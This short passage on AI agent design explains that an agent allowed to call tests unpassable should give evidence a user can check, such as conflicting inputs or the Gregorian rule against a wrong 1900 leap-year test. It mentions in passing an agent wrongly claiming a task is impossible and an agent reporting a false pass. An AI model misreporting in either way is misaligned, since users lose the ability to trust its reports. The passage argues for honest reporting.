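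An agent that is allowed to report that the tests can't be passed correctly might do so when the task is only difficult, so its report should include evidence the user can check. If two tests conflict, the report can name an input for which they require different outputs. If a leap-year suite wrongly expects "yes" for 1900, the report can quote the Gregorian rule next to that test and add that the code passes all the others. The user can confirm this in a minute and correct the test. A report that the agent tried many times and failed is weaker evidence, because another agent might succeed, but it is still more useful than a false pass.
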